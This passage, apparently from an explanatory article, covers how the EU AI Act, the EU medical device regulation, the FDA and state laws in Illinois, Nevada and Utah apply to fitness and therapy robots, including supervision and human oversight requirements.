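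The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Even then, a model already on the market generally doesn't have to meet them until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of that model. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

Until then, a gym must take steps to help its staff, including the instructor, understand AI, but it doesn't have to ensure that they reach any particular level.

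### Coaches that count as medical devices

Under the EU's medical device regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, whether a product is a medical device depends on the purpose the manufacturer gives it. A robot sold to help people run 5 kilometres is a fitness product, but the same robot would probably be a medical device if it were sold to restore movement after a stroke or to treat autistic children.

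The regulation requires the manufacturer to assess risks, provide clinical evidence, monitor the product's performance after sale and report serious incidents. This monitoring is a kind of after-session review, but it covers all the manufacturer's customers together, so a therapist couldn't use it to check how yesterday's session went. No general rule requires a clinician to be present, but a manufacturer whose evidence comes only from supervised sessions, as in the DREAM trials, would have trouble justifying unsupervised use.

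Devices that need an outside body's approval can also fall under the AI Act's human oversight duty, Article 14, from August 2028. The European Commission must specify by August 2027 where it can limit the Act's requirements because product rules already give equal protection. The oversight duty is among the requirements it may limit, so a company designing a therapy robot now can't be sure which version of the duty will apply.

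Regulation in the United States also depends on intended use. The Food and Drug Administration's category for computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders covers prescription products used alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. The clinician doesn't have to attend every session.

### State laws on AI therapy

Illinois is much stricter. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025), only licensed professionals may provide therapy to the public. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping notes, but remain fully responsible for it. Before using AI to help with a recorded or transcribed session, they must get the client's written consent.

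A professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan, but the professional has to review and approve it. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000.

Under Illinois law, therapeutic communication includes reassuring someone in distress and giving feedback on behaviour. That seems to cover the DREAM robot's "Well done!", so an Illinois clinic using the same system would probably break the law, even with two therapists in the room. Full teleoperation seems legally safer, because the therapist conducts the session and the robot only relays the therapist's words. It is less clear whether a therapist may approve a language model's replies one by one.

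The law doesn't affect robots that coach runners or help with arm exercises after a stroke, because they don't offer mental or behavioural health care. It also exempts public self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. As a result, a company might be able to sell a gratitude robot as self-help with nobody supervising it, while a psychologist who watched every session couldn't use the same robot for therapy. The ban on detecting mental states also rules out one possible safeguard, software that alerts the psychologist when a client seems distressed. A short questionnaire with a fixed scoring rule would probably still be legal.

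In 2025, Nevada also restricted the use of AI to provide mental health care, while Utah allowed mental health chatbots as long as they disclose that they are not human. A robot that meets Utah's rules could still be illegal to use for therapy in Illinois.
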